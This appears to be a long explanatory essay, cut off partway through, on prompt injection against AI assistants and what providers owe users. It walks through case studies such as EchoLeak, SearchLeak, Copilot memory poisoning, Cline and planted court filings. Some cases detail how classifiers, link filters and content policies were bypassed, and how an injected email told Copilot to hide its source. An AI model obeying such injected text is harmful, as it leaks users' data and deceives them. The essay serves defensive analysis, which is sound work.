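# What providers of AI features owe their users against prompt injection: hardening before launch, disclosure and liability

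## What prompt injection is and who is involved

Prompt injection is an attack on software that uses a large language model. The attacker writes text that the model later processes and follows as an instruction, against the wishes of the user or of the company that offers the software. The text may sit in an email, on a web page, in a shared document or inside an image. The damage depends mostly on what the software can do. A chatbot with no tools may give a false or ridiculous answer, while an assistant with access to a mailbox may send private messages to a stranger.

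Companies have added AI assistants to email, search, browsers and coding tools, knowing that no complete defence against prompt injection exists. What they owe their users is a question for engineers as well as for courts and legislatures, and the answer depends on fairly technical facts about how an attack gets in and who could have stopped it.

### How an assistant assembles its prompt

In an imaginary but plausible example, an accounting firm has switched on an assistant inside its staff's email program. The assistant can read the user's mailbox, search the user's files and send messages. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) already listed personal assistants that read email, reach personal data and send email among the likely targets of prompt injection.

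When an employee asks an inbox assistant to "summarise this morning's mail", the model receives more than that request. The Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), a public document on how OpenAI's models should behave, describes a conversation as a list of messages, each with a role. System messages come from OpenAI, developer messages from the company that builds the application, user messages from the person typing, assistant messages from the model, and tool messages from programs that the model can call. Here, the developer message would hold the provider's standing instructions and a list of the available tools. The model responds by generating a message addressed to one of those tools, such as the mailbox search. The application runs the search and adds the result, in this case the full text of a dozen emails, to the list as a tool message. It then runs the model again on the longer list, and repeats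 this until the model generates a signal that it has finished.

The Model Spec ranks these messages by authority. Developer messages override user messages, while tool messages and quoted passages inside other messages have "No Authority". An instruction in an incoming email should therefore carry no authority unless someone with higher authority has delegated it.

That is a rule about how the model should behave, and no separate software enforces it. Before the model runs, the application's message list becomes one long sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), with special markers to show where each role begins and ends. The provider's instructions, the employee's request and the stranger's email all sit in that sequence, and the model learns only through training to give them different weight. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) describes training a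 model on conversations in which a lower-ranking message conflicts with a higher-ranking one, and rewarding it for obeying the higher. On one internal test of conflicts between system and user messages, a small GPT-5 model improved from 0.84 to 0.95. That is a real gain, but the model still fell short of a perfect score, whereas a file permission holds every time unless it has a bug.

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, studied how role markers affect the internal activity of several models. They wrapped the same passages of ordinary web text in each marker in turn and trained a simple classifier to detect the marker from the model's internal activity. When they ran the classifier on injected text, it assigned the text to the role whose style the text imitated, regardless of the marker around it. Across 1,000 attempts to make an AI agent leak data,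 the attack succeeded 2% of the time where this confusion was weakest and 70% of the time where it was strongest. This correlation could have other explanations, but it is consistent with the idea that models tend to treat text that sounds like the user as if it came from the user.

### Where the term comes from

On 11 September 2022 Riley Goodside posted experiments in which he asked GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of the time, to translate a sentence into French. The sentence contained a direction to ignore the request and output something else. GPT-3 followed that direction, even after he added a warning that the text might contain such tricks. The next day, in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, the software developer Simon Willison (2022) named the trick and explained that programmers were already building products by joining a fixed instruction to whatever text a user supplied,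 so anyone who supplied the text could override the instruction. Four days later, in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection*, Willison (2022) wrote that he knew how to beat many other exploits but had no idea how to beat this one reliably.

In these first examples the attacker was the user. In February 2023, Greshake and colleagues described attacks by third parties, which they called indirect prompt injection. An attacker could plant text where an assistant was likely to retrieve it, or email it to someone whose assistant would process the mail. The researchers tried this on real products as well as their own test systems. Microsoft's Bing chat, for instance, could summarise the web page a user had open, and they found that instructions on the page affected the model even when the user could not see them.

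In August 2023, Martin R of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) defined prompt injection in *Thinking about the security of AI systems* as a user creating an input that makes a model misbehave. By December 2025, his colleague David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, defined it as developers joining their own instructions to untrusted content (anything that someone other than the user or provider could have written) and then treating the model's response as if a robust boundary separated the two. The first definition attributes prompt injection to a badly behaved user, while the second attributes it to how the system was built. This difference matters a great deal for any argument about responsibility.

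### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

The US standards institute NIST (2025) classifies prompt injection attacks by who carries them out. In direct injection, the system's main user types instructions that compete with the more trusted ones from the application's designer. In indirect injection, a third party alters a resource that the system will later process, such as a document or web page. NIST notes that indirect injection in many cases harms the main user. It defines a jailbreak as a direct attack meant to get around restrictions on the model's output, for example to obtain dangerous instructions the model would normally refuse to give.

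Other sources distinguish prompt injection from jailbreaking differently. The UK government's guidance *AI Insights*, updated in March 2026, describes jailbreaking as an attempt to reach the model's internal workings and prompt injection as manipulation of its output, which is hard to reconcile with NIST's distinction. Under Willison's definition, quoted in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, an attack counts as prompt injection only if somebody has joined trusted and untrusted text, while jailbreaking targets the safety filters inside the model.

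The dispute over terms matters in practice. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, observed that developers who confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking often dismiss both, because they do not see it as their problem if a model embarrasses its maker with a recipe for napalm. But a business that runs an inbox assistant has good reason to care about prompt injection, since a stranger's email can redirect the assistant.

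Some cases have features of both direct and indirect injection. In one example from the Model Spec, a user pastes in an article on productivity and asks for a summary to send to colleagues. The article's last line is an instruction to the assistant to search the user's email for social security numbers and forward what it finds. A third party wrote the line, but it has the user's authority because the user pasted it into their message without quotation marks. OpenAI wants the model to notice that the line looks out of place and to ask before doing anything. The model has to judge how plausible the line is, so a more plausible one would be harder to catch. Since the user is the victim, the case belongs with indirect injection for most purposes.

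### SQL injection and the confused deputy

Willison named prompt injection by analogy with SQL injection, a much older attack on websites. SQL is the language programs use to query databases. A carelessly written program builds its query by pasting a visitor's input into a line of SQL, so a visitor who types a username followed by a command to delete a table can get the table deleted. Parameterised queries prevent this by putting a placeholder in the query and sending the username separately. The database engine then never interprets the username as a command, whatever characters it contains.

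In 2022 Willison hoped for something similar for language models, with one slot for instructions and another for data. Niel Thiart soon pointed out that one of OpenAI's models already had separate fields for "instruction" and "input", and that attacks placed in the input still worked. By April 2023 Willison had concluded that this separation was extremely difficult, if not impossible, to implement on the current architecture.

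NIST still compares prompt injection to SQL injection, tracing many of the weaknesses of these applications to data and instructions reaching the model through the same channel. David C largely agrees about the cause but considers the comparison dangerous, because he worries that security professionals will infer that a similar fix exists. A database engine handles commands and values differently, so a programmer can enforce the difference, but a language model only predicts the next token from the text so far. Training the model to prefer instructions, marking the data sections and scanning for attacks all try to add a distinction that the technology lacks, and he thinks it very possible that nobody will ever fully fix the vulnerability.

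David C proposes a different model, the confused deputy. This is an old term in computer security for a component with high privileges that a less privileged party tricks into acting on its behalf. The inbox assistant fits because it may open the client files and the stranger may not, yet the stranger's email gets the assistant to open them. Engineers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls the language model an "inherently confusable deputy" and concludes that designers should assume the trick will sometimes work and limit what it can achieve. He describes the worst case as whatever would happen if the attacker had direct access to the assistant's tools. He also reports a rule from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. An assistant that has just read a stranger's email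 should then be able to do only what the provider would let that stranger do.

People want an inbox assistant because it can read outside messages and act on them using the user's files, so applying the rule strictly would make the product much less useful.

### Private data, untrusted content and an exit channel

According to Willison (2025), the most exposed assistants combine three capabilities, which he calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside that could carry the data off. Email is an obvious way to send data out, but an assistant can also leak it by making a request to a web server, loading an image from an outside address, or showing the user a link to click, because the address itself can contain the stolen text. Willison notes that vendors who fixed reported attacks of this kind usually did so by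 blocking the assistant's means of sending data out.

If any one of the three properties is missing, this theft fails. An assistant with no exit channel can still be fooled, but it cannot send the files anywhere. One that handles only mail from within the firm is much harder for a stranger to reach. The "Agents Rule of Two", a later rule of thumb that Willison quotes, builds on the same idea. Under it, an agent that needs all three properties in a single session should not run without supervision, such as a human who approves its actions.

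The combination describes the conditions for stealing data, but other harms don't require all of them. In David C's example, a recruiter uses a model to score job applications, and a candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve the application. No data is stolen, but the score is wrong and another applicant may lose an interview. NIST likewise counts false summaries and disabled functions among the effects of indirect injection.

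The inbox assistant has all three capabilities by design. The mailbox alone nearly supplies them, because it holds private data, accepts text from anyone who knows the address, and sends messages out.

### One attack, in outline

The attacker needs only the email address of someone at the accounting firm. He sends what looks like a routine enquiry from a supplier. It includes a passage, perhaps in text that blends into the background, worded as a request from the employee to the assistant. The message has no effect when it arrives.

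Some hours later the employee asks for a summary of the morning's mail. The application fetches the new messages, including the attacker's passage, and appends them to the token sequence. The model starts on the summary, but it also generates a call to the file search, looking for a client's tax documents. The application runs the search because the employee is entitled to see those files, and the documents come back as another tool message. The model then generates a call to email their contents to an address in the attacker's message. The provider's code allows the call because the employee's account may send email. The employee sees an accurate summary of the morning's mail.

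The attack may well fail on the first try, since the same text does not always produce the same behaviour, but the attacker can send another email with almost no effort. David C expects that attackers will need to refine their attempts, so he advises system owners to log tool calls. A run of failed calls may be the first visible sign of an attack.

Several things, mostly under different parties' control, could have stopped the attack. The model might have ignored the passage. The provider's code might have blocked messages to any new outside address once the assistant had processed outside mail, or shown the employee the draft before sending it. The firm might have kept its client folders out of the assistant's reach.

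### The parties

| Party | In the example | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The company that trained the model | Training, the role format, rules that rank above the application's own |
| Feature provider | The company behind the email program | Standing instructions, available tools, what content enters the prompt, the code that permits or blocks each action, default settings |
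| Business customer | The accounting firm | Whether staff get the feature, which mailboxes and folders it reaches |
| User | The employee | Requests, any approvals the feature asks for, any extra tools the employee may connect |
| Third party | The client whose tax documents leak | Almost nothing, once the firm holds the data |
| Attacker | The sender of the email | The wording and timing of the message |

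One company can fill more than one row of the table. OpenAI is both model developer and feature provider for ChatGPT, because it trains the models and sells the product. Terms also differ between sources. In the Model Spec, a "developer" is a customer who builds on OpenAI's models, listed in the table as the feature provider. EU law calls the business customer a "deployer".

Control also depends on what a party can see, which puts users at a disadvantage. OpenAI notes that users typically see only the messages meant for them and may not know that system or developer messages exist. The employee in the example had no particular reason to suspect that a hidden passage had entered the prompt. Feature providers may not see everything either, because OpenAI may insert system messages they do not know about.

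Users can also create the dangerous combination themselves. Willison points to the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting outside tools to an assistant, which encourages people to combine tools from different sources. A user might connect a mailbox from one vendor to a web tool from another, a combination neither vendor chose. With the inbox assistant, the feature provider chose the combination before the accounting firm switched it on.

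## The kinds of injection attack and what each can do

Injected text can arrive by email, as it did at the accounting firm, or through a link, a shared document, a bank transfer or the title of a bug report. The party who could most easily have stopped the attack varies. For any attack, it helps to ask where the text enters the prompt, whether it persists after the conversation ends, and how the result leaves the system. That result may be stolen data, an action such as publishing a file, or a false statement that a person believes.

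An injection's route of entry and its effects vary independently. A malicious email and a malicious web page enter by different routes, but both may leak data through the same image trick, and either can plant a memory in the assistant. "Zero-click", a common label in security reports, means only that the victim need do nothing beyond using the assistant as usual.

### Mail and documents: EchoLeak

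Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, explained how his team at Aim Labs, a security research group, could steal data from Microsoft 365 Copilot by sending one email. Copilot is the assistant built into Microsoft's office software. When an employee asks it something, it searches the employee's mailbox, files and Teams chats and puts what it finds into the prompt. An outsider with no access to a company's Copilot can therefore get text into its prompts by emailing an employee.

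Copilot first had to retrieve the email and add it to the prompt. It retrieves material that resembles the employee's question, which an attacker cannot know in advance. So the researchers wrote one long email with sections headed as guides to different workplace topics (onboarding, HR questions, leave of absence) and put the same instructions in each. They assumed that Copilot would split the email into pieces and index each one separately. Microsoft does not publish how its retrieval works, but Copilot did retrieve the test email for questions on various topics.

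Microsoft also screened incoming text with a classifier trained to recognise injections. The researchers got past it by wording the instructions as requests to the human recipient and never mentioning AI or Copilot. Ravia thinks such an email is inherently difficult, though not impossible, to detect because it reads like ordinary office mail.

The instructions asked for the most sensitive information in the prompt, attached to the end of a web address on the attacker's server, which Copilot would then show as a link. Microsoft filtered outside links from Copilot's answers, but the filter removed only those with the address directly after the link text. Markdown, the notation Copilot uses for formatting, also allows the address to go on a separate line, and the filter left those links in place. At this stage the attack worked if the employee clicked the link.

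An image removes the need for a click because the browser requests its address automatically. The researchers had to get around a Content Security Policy, which limited the domains from which the browser would load images. They searched the permitted domains for a Microsoft service that would fetch an outside address on request. A SharePoint function did so only if the employee had accepted an invitation to the attacker's site, but a Teams function had no such condition. The browser contacted Teams, which the policy allowed, and Teams requested the attacker's address.

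The email also included a request that the recipient never refer to it, for compliance reasons, so Copilot did not list it among the sources for its answer.

Microsoft designed every safeguard in this chain, and two of the failures were ordinary web bugs. A filter missed a variant of the notation it was checking, and a permitted domain would relay requests anywhere. Ravia wrote that, as far as the team knew, neither administrators' settings nor users' behaviour could have prevented the attack. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) dates the private report to January 2025, the full fix to May and publication to 11 June. The fix was made on Microsoft's servers, so customers had nothing to install. Microsoft reportedly also added options to keep outside communications away from Copilot in some contexts, which would give business customers a control they had lacked.

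The flaw's public identifier is CVE-2025-32711. Microsoft scored its severity at 9.3 out of 10 and the US National Vulnerability Database scored it at 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). The paper also describes a related attack, ShadowLeak, on users who had connected ChatGPT's Deep Research function to Gmail. A crafted email held invisible instructions to find sensitive mail and visit a web address containing it. The request left from OpenAI's servers, so it need not have left any trace in the user's browser or the employer's monitoring software, and only OpenAI was in a position to notice it. OpenAI received a report of ShadowLeak in June 2025 and fixed the flaw in early August.

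An injection can arrive in a text field as well as in an email. Vissers and Van hamme (2026), in *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, tested the assistant of a Dutch online bank by sending a transfer of €0.02 with an injection in the description. When the customer asked about recent transactions, the assistant read the description and could present a personalised phishing message inside the bank's own app. The attack works without any data leaving the bank, because the attacker's aim is to reach the customer. Vissers and Van hamme work for a firm that sells this kind of testing, so they have an interest in the result, but the mechanism is not surprising.

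### Links that carry a prompt: SearchLeak

Some assistants let a link open them with a question already filled in, because the web address can contain the question. Microsoft's Copilot Enterprise Search, a version of Copilot for searching company data, also ran the question immediately. *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) describes how the security firm Varonis exploited this. The attacker sends a link to a real Microsoft address with a prompt inside it, the victim clicks once, and Copilot starts searching the victim's mailbox.

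The demonstration prompt told Copilot to insert the title of an email into the address of an image. As a safeguard, Microsoft wrapped the finished answer in a block that makes a browser treat any page code as plain text. But Copilot's answer appears on screen while the model is still generating it, so the browser rendered the code and requested the image before the wrapper arrived. The image address pointed to Bing's image search, which the security policy permitted, and Bing's servers then fetched the attacker's address, which contained the email title.

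Taler says an attacker could reach calendars, salary data and acquisition plans, among other things, because Copilot searches with the user's permissions. The published prompt extracts only an email's subject line, but that is enough to expose a login code if a service puts one there.

The prompt in such a link, like the pasted article in OpenAI's example, is a stranger's text where the user's own request should be, so teaching a model to distrust emails and web pages would not help.

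Microsoft was again best placed to block the attack, most simply by showing the prompt and waiting for the user to send it. Taler also advises security teams to watch for Copilot links that contain page code, and users to inspect links before clicking. The advice to users seems weak, because people are usually told to check the domain and this domain was genuine. The relay trick was also familiar by then, since EchoLeak had used Teams in the same way a year earlier. This attack used another Microsoft service on a list of permitted domains.

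Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), the 4 June advisory for CVE-2026-42824, labels the flaw critical, although its base score is 6.5. Microsoft had already fixed the flaw and did not ask customers to take any action.

### Stored memory

Many assistants now save facts about the user, such as a preferred language or a current project, and add them to later prompts. An injection saved with these facts can affect conversations in which the attacker's text no longer appears. The security researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated this on Microsoft 365 Copilot at a DEF CON conference in Singapore and described it in Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*.

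Copilot had a tool for recording memories, which Microsoft had switched on by default for business customers. Rehberger mentioned the tool in a document, and when a user had Copilot read it, Copilot falsely recorded that the user was 102 years old and preferred answers in Chinese. A small note saying "Memory updated" appeared under the user's prompt. The same method could delete memories.

The more harmful version used an innocent-looking biography of Albert Einstein with an instruction in the middle to save a memory if the user replied "yes" or "no". Copilot summarised the biography and asked whether the information had been helpful. Either answer triggered the instruction. Rehberger calls this delayed tool invocation, and reports that it often gets an attack past guardrails that would otherwise stop it.

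According to the planted memory, the user wanted passwords and codes displayed immediately in a preview window, using a font from Rehberger's server, with the password written into the font's address. From then on, whenever the user pasted a password into Copilot, the preview opened and the browser requested the font, which sent the password to Rehberger. Copilot removed image tags from these previews but let fonts load from outside servers.

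Microsoft told him that it had fixed the memory attacks by 6 December 2025, and it closed the font leak on 5 March 2026, almost five months after his first report. Microsoft's entry for CVE-2026-24299, *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), gives it a score of 5.3, well below EchoLeak's. The SearchLeak advisory has the same title.

That score may understate how persistent the attack is. Closing the attacker's route in does not delete what is already stored, and Rehberger notes that the compromise lasts until someone cleans out the memory by hand. Blocking the font request makes this memory harmless, but would do nothing about one that only biases the assistant's advice. The provider is the obvious party to act, since it decides when the assistant may write to memory. Rehberger would allow automatic saving only when the user's own message clearly asks for it, and otherwise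 have the assistant suggest a memory.

### Images and disguised text

Attackers can disguise the instruction in any of these attacks. *Mitigating The Risks Of Prompt Injection* (Smith, 2026) lists white text on a white background, tiny fonts, document metadata, images and invisible Unicode characters as hiding places. All of these hide the instruction from a human reader but leave it legible to the model.

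Attackers can also use invisible characters to hide the data they steal. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot from February 2024, in which a phishing email made Copilot search the user's inbox and hide what it found as invisible characters in a link. The attack worked only if the user clicked it. Microsoft fixed the flaw that July, half a year before Aim Labs reported EchoLeak.

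Attackers use encoding for a different purpose, to get past software that scans for attacks. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* describes how researchers at Salt Labs tried it on Manus, an AI agent that can connect to a user's Gmail account. Manus recognised a plainly worded hidden instruction and warned the user. The researchers then sent harmless JavaScript written in an obscure style that uses only a few symbols. Manus decoded it, ran it on a server, and only afterwards notified the user that something looked suspicious. The developers have since blocked this method. SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026) reports that a researcher at the security firm Adversa used the same idea on Grok, xAI's assistant, by putting encrypted instructions and their key on one web page.

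The provider is again best placed to defend against these attacks, but it can do more about some disguises than others. It can strip invisible characters, or pass on only the text that a person would see on the page. No similar rule covers every encoding, because a capable model can decode schemes that nobody thought to scan for. Manus's more basic mistake was to let code from a stranger's email run at all, which ordinary software can forbid without recognising the attack. Attackers also don't need a disguise, since EchoLeak's instructions were in plain English, addressed to an employee.

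### Tools, plug-ins and code repositories

Coding agents constantly read material written by strangers, such as bug reports, documentation and the output of other programs, and they can often run commands. The best-documented case of 2026 involves Cline, which makes such an agent. *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026) gives the company's account.

In December 2025 Cline set up a workflow on GitHub, where it keeps its code, to have Anthropic's Claude sort incoming issues. Issues are bug reports or requests that any GitHub user can file. Cline let Claude respond to issues from anyone and run shell commands. A stranger could therefore put instructions in an issue's title and have Claude run commands on the machine that handled the job.

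That machine had no permission to change Cline's code, but it shared a cache, a store of files that speeds up later jobs, with the nightly workflow that published new versions. An attacker could flood the cache until GitHub deleted the legitimate files, then replace them with altered ones. When the nightly workflow loaded those files, the attacker's code would run with access to the tokens (in effect, passwords) that Cline used for publishing.

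The researcher Adnan Khan reported the problem on 1 January 2026. Cline did nothing until he published it on 9 February, and then removed the workflow within half an hour. It also began replacing its tokens, but it deleted the wrong one for npm, the registry from which developers install Cline's command-line program. On 17 February someone used the token that still worked to publish a new version of the program, which also installed OpenClaw, a separate AI agent. The altered version stayed up for about eight hours, and LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) cites an estimate of some 4,000 downloads.

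Rizwan describes the injection as something an attacker could do and does not identify the intruder. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026) traces the break-in to one issue with an injection in its title. In a statement reproduced by the AI Incident Database, Khan says that he tested only on a copy of the repository, which suggests that somebody else attacked the real one.

The intruder could have published something much worse, and the damage stayed small because they chose not to. Cline stresses that OpenClaw is a legitimate project, that the rest of the package was unchanged and that no user data leaked, all of which may be true. The developers who installed the program in those eight hours could have done little about it, since it came from the official source.

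In this case the business customer was best placed to prevent the attack. Cline sells an AI product, but it was also a customer that had configured someone else's model for its own use. It chose to give the model shell access and to let any GitHub user reach it, which Rizwan concedes was "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access". An accounting firm that turns on an inbox assistant doesn't make choices like these.

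The hostile text may even come from the tool's own vendor. *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (The Hacker News, December 2026) reported that a developer had received error messages from the cloud company's official command-line tool containing instructions for his AI agent to send back his login name, his IP address, the location of his code and the agent's own operating instructions. Alibaba Cloud said this was a countermeasure against suspected automated abuse and that it would stop returning such messages as prompts. The tests come from one person's machine, and one other user could not reproduce the behaviour, but the company's statement largely confirms that the text came from Alibaba Cloud. The usual advice about plug-ins, to check that a tool is genuine, would not have helped.

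### A web page that plants a memory

Microsoft's security researchers give an invented example of an attack that doesn't fit neatly into one category. A finance director clicks a "Summarize with AI" button on a blog. The button is a link that opens an AI assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt asks for a summary, but it also tells the assistant to remember a certain cloud company as the best choice for enterprise investments. Weeks later the director asks the assistant to compare cloud companies. It strongly recommends that company, and the director's firm signs a contract worth millions.

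This attack could be classed as a web page, link or memory attack, so a list of types does not classify it clearly. The three questions of how the text enters, whether it persists and how the result gets out still have clear answers. The text enters the conversation through a link, as if the user had written it, and persists in memory. The result gets out as advice to a person with the authority to spend money. Blocking exit channels would not help because no private data moves.

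| Case | Where the text enters | Does it persist? | What gets out | Best placed to block it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Email that Copilot retrieves | Only while the email stays in the mailbox | Data, through an image and Teams | Microsoft |
| SearchLeak | Link, in the user's place | No | Data, through an image and Bing | Microsoft |
| Copilot memory | Uploaded document | Until someone deletes the memory | Passwords, through a font | Microsoft |
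| Manus | Encoded text in an email | No | Code run on a server | Manus |
| Cline | Title of a GitHub issue | In the cache, then through a stolen token | An unauthorised software release | Cline, as business customer |
| "Summarize with AI" | Link on a web page | Until someone deletes the memory | Biased advice | The assistant's provider |

The example also exposes a gap in the rule that an assistant should lose privileges once it has read a stranger's text. When the director asks about cloud companies, the only text from a stranger is one sentence in memory, which looks like the director's own preference. The rule works only if the provider has stored where each memory came from. David Kasabji of the security company Conscia recommends this in IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*, along with expiry dates for memories from doubtful sources. He adds that testing an assistant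 in a single session gives very little indication of how it will behave after weeks of accumulated memory.

In this example, the user can view and delete the memory, as Copilot and most other assistants allow, but few people will think to look for a sentence they don't know is there. The provider can intervene when the link opens, when the assistant saves the memory and when it later uses it.

### What people have done outside research

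Companies already try a milder form of the finance director's attack. Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers looked at links to AI assistants in email traffic and found about 50 different prompts, from 31 companies, meant to plant a lasting recommendation in the assistant's memory. All were real businesses, in fields including health, finance and legal services, and one was a security vendor. Several free tools generate such links. The researchers give no figure for how many attempts changed an assistant's memory, and they say the effect varied between assistants and over time.

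Kasabji says that attackers are not yet using memory poisoning widely and that the demonstrations come mainly from researchers. This fits Microsoft's finding if "attackers" means criminals, since the people planting the prompts Microsoft found work in marketing.

In court cases the attackers have been litigants and their lawyers. In May 2026 a labour court in Parauapebas, in the Brazilian state of Pará, found white text on a white background in a claimant's petition. The text was an instruction for any AI to contest the petition only superficially and not to challenge the documents. The likelier target was software used by the other side's lawyers, since a court does not contest a petition, though Smith describes the target as the court's system. The court's own AI tool, Galileu, flagged the text, according to AI Incident Database's *Galileo* (2026). The judge imposed a penalty of 10% of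 the claim's value, according to Elias, Matias Advogados' *Institutional AI and Sanctions* (2026). That is roughly R$84,000, based on the claim value of R$842,500.87 given in Sagin's *Quando a petição vira armadilha*.

The OECD's *Lawyer Sanctioned for Prompt Injection Attempt to Manipulate Court AI System* (2026), an AI-generated summary that may be inaccurate, reports that a court in Bahia sanctioned another lawyer for a similar attempt. A technical note from Brazil's National Council of Justice (CNJ, 2026) proposes measures for courts to prevent, detect and audit hidden commands.

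In the Connecticut case, *Elliott v. New York Bariatric Group*, Matthew Elliott, who represented himself, put white text in his motions asking any AI reviewer to agree with him and to grant relief that the clerk had refused. Bush and Gray (2026) report in *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks* that Judge Walter Spader noticed odd white space while reading the file on paper. They believe his ruling of 6 August 2026 is the first in the US to sanction an injection aimed at a court. The court took away Elliott's electronic filing privileges and said that it did not use AI to review filings, so the text could not have influenced it. Cases like this one involve clumsy attempts, and a better-hidden instruction that worked might not have led to a ruling.

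Criminals are also interested in prompt injection. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security firm Zscaler had found websites with hidden text meant to get AI agents to make cryptocurrency payments. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools for attacks on AI agents. Both reports are evidence of intent and attempts, but not of financial losses.

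### Confirmed theft and loss

Of these cases, the Cline incident is the clearest confirmed harm. An outsider obtained a publishing token and used it to install unrequested software on other people's computers, an attack that traces back to an injected issue title. The company reports no stolen user data, and no account of the incident gives a monetary figure for the damage.

The advisories for the Microsoft flaws report no evidence of exploitation. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* cites Microsoft's statement that nobody had exploited EchoLeak in the wild, and Ravia reports that the company confirmed no customers were affected. Microsoft marked exploitation as "No" in its SearchLeak advisory, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA marked it as "none" for Rehberger's findings. ShadowLeak has no known victims. Nothing in the Alibaba Cloud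 reporting shows that any agent sent the data, although the company has not said whether it received any.

Microsoft runs the service and can search its own records, so its word counts for more than an outsider's guess. But it is also judging its own product, and an advisory entry reflects what was known when it was written. Several of these attacks were also designed to leave little for the victim to find. EchoLeak's email instructed Copilot not to mention it, and ShadowLeak's traffic never passed through the victim's network. Tampering with memory is even harder for the victim to detect. According to Microsoft's documentation, as Rehberger quoted it in April 2026, changes to Copilot's memory create no entries in the audit log, so a firm could not have used that log to check whether anyone had tampered with its staff's memories.

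## Does a flaw that cannot be removed still leave a duty?

When one of these attacks succeeds, the provider can argue that it isn't at fault for failing to build a language model immune to prompt injection, because nobody knows how to build one. That is partly right, but how far the argument holds depends on what kind of flaw prompt injection is, and vendors and researchers disagree about that.

### Vulnerability, misuse or user error

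A vulnerability is a weakness that lets an attacker make a system do something it should not. Residual risk is what remains after the provider has taken the available measures. Misuse means using a working product for a purpose the provider forbids, and user error is an honest mistake, such as sending a file to the wrong address. People argue over these labels because customers expect providers to fix vulnerabilities, but not to answer for every misuse or mistake.

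David C treats prompt injection as both a class of vulnerability and a residual risk that no product can fully remove. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), a post about its AI browser, presents it as a new threat beyond user error and software vulnerabilities. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* defines it as a type of social engineering attack. Social engineering normally means tricking a person into giving something away, so this definition puts the model in that person's place.

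Vendors also classify individual reports differently. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix* quotes Anthropic's view that one such flaw fell outside its threat model because users choose the extensions and grant the permissions. But the magazine's *Claude Desktop Extensions Vulnerable to Web-Based Prompt Injection* reports that injection flaws in three of Anthropic's own extensions received a high-severity score of 8.9 through the company's reporting programme. In Security Boulevard's *We Need a Shared Responsibility Model for AI*, a security company executive complains that vendors almost always told the firm's researchers that such flaws were not their problem, but concedes that the social engineering label may be technically defensible.

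Considering the model and the product separately resolves much of this disagreement. The model's tendency to follow instructions in the text it reads is a limitation of the technology. EchoLeak exploited that tendency, but it also needed two ordinary web bugs, which Microsoft could fix without making the model immune. Any risk left after the fix was residual. The label "misuse" fits direct injection fairly well, since the person typing is the attacker. "User error" is a fair label only if there was something the user could have noticed.

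### The argument that no duty is breached

The case for the provider is short:

1. A provider owes its users only what it is able to do.
2. No method removes prompt injection from a model that reads untrusted text.
3. So a provider that leaves prompt injection in its product breaches no duty.

Nobody can have a duty to do the impossible, and no company can currently ship a model that never follows instructions in a stranger's text. Providers therefore have no duty to remove the flaw, but they may still have a duty to do something else about it.

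Suppose a company rents out storage lockers, and a skilled thief can pick any lock. A customer who complains only that the lock could be picked has no case. Another customer complains that the company knew this and still advertised the lockers as a safe place for passports, while keeping the spare keys to every locker behind one such lock in an unguarded yard. The company can't defend itself against her complaint by saying that any lock can be picked, because it could have stored the keys differently, guarded the yard, changed its advertising or refused to store passports.

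The comparison with locks favors AI providers in one respect, because a thief has to be at each lock in person, while an attacker can email the same injection to thousands of people.

### What the impossibility results prove

The claim that no method removes prompt injection has wide support. OpenAI considers it unlikely that anyone will ever fully solve the problem. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports the same view from Ariel Fogel of OWASP, a non-profit that ranks software security risks. The survey *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that existing defences reduce the risk but do not solve the problem in general. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) reports that attackers who keep rewriting their injections still sometimes succeed against specially trained agents.

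This evidence covers methods that people have tried. Two papers from 2026 try to prove that certain kinds of success are impossible.

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, point out that a model converts each token into a list of numbers by the same rule, whoever wrote it. The word "send" therefore starts out the same in the provider's instructions and in a stranger's email. They then consider the best possible classifier for separating trusted from untrusted text using only the model's internal numbers. If both kinds of text are equally common, its error rate is ½(1 − *d*), where *d* runs from 0, when the two kinds look identical, to 1, when they do not overlap, so any overlap leaves some error. They add that training on a finite number of examples cannot guarantee the right behaviour for the unlimited number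 of ways to encode the same message.

The formula is a standard result in statistics, but the paper's conclusion depends on the assumption that trusted and untrusted text still overlap deep inside the model, after it has taken the context into account. The error could also be small. If *d* were 0.98, the classifier would be wrong 1% of the time, though an attacker would look for those cases. The most important limit, which Pant and colleagues state themselves, is that their theorem covers systems in which the model's own computation decides what it may do, and excludes those in which separate software authorises the tool calls.

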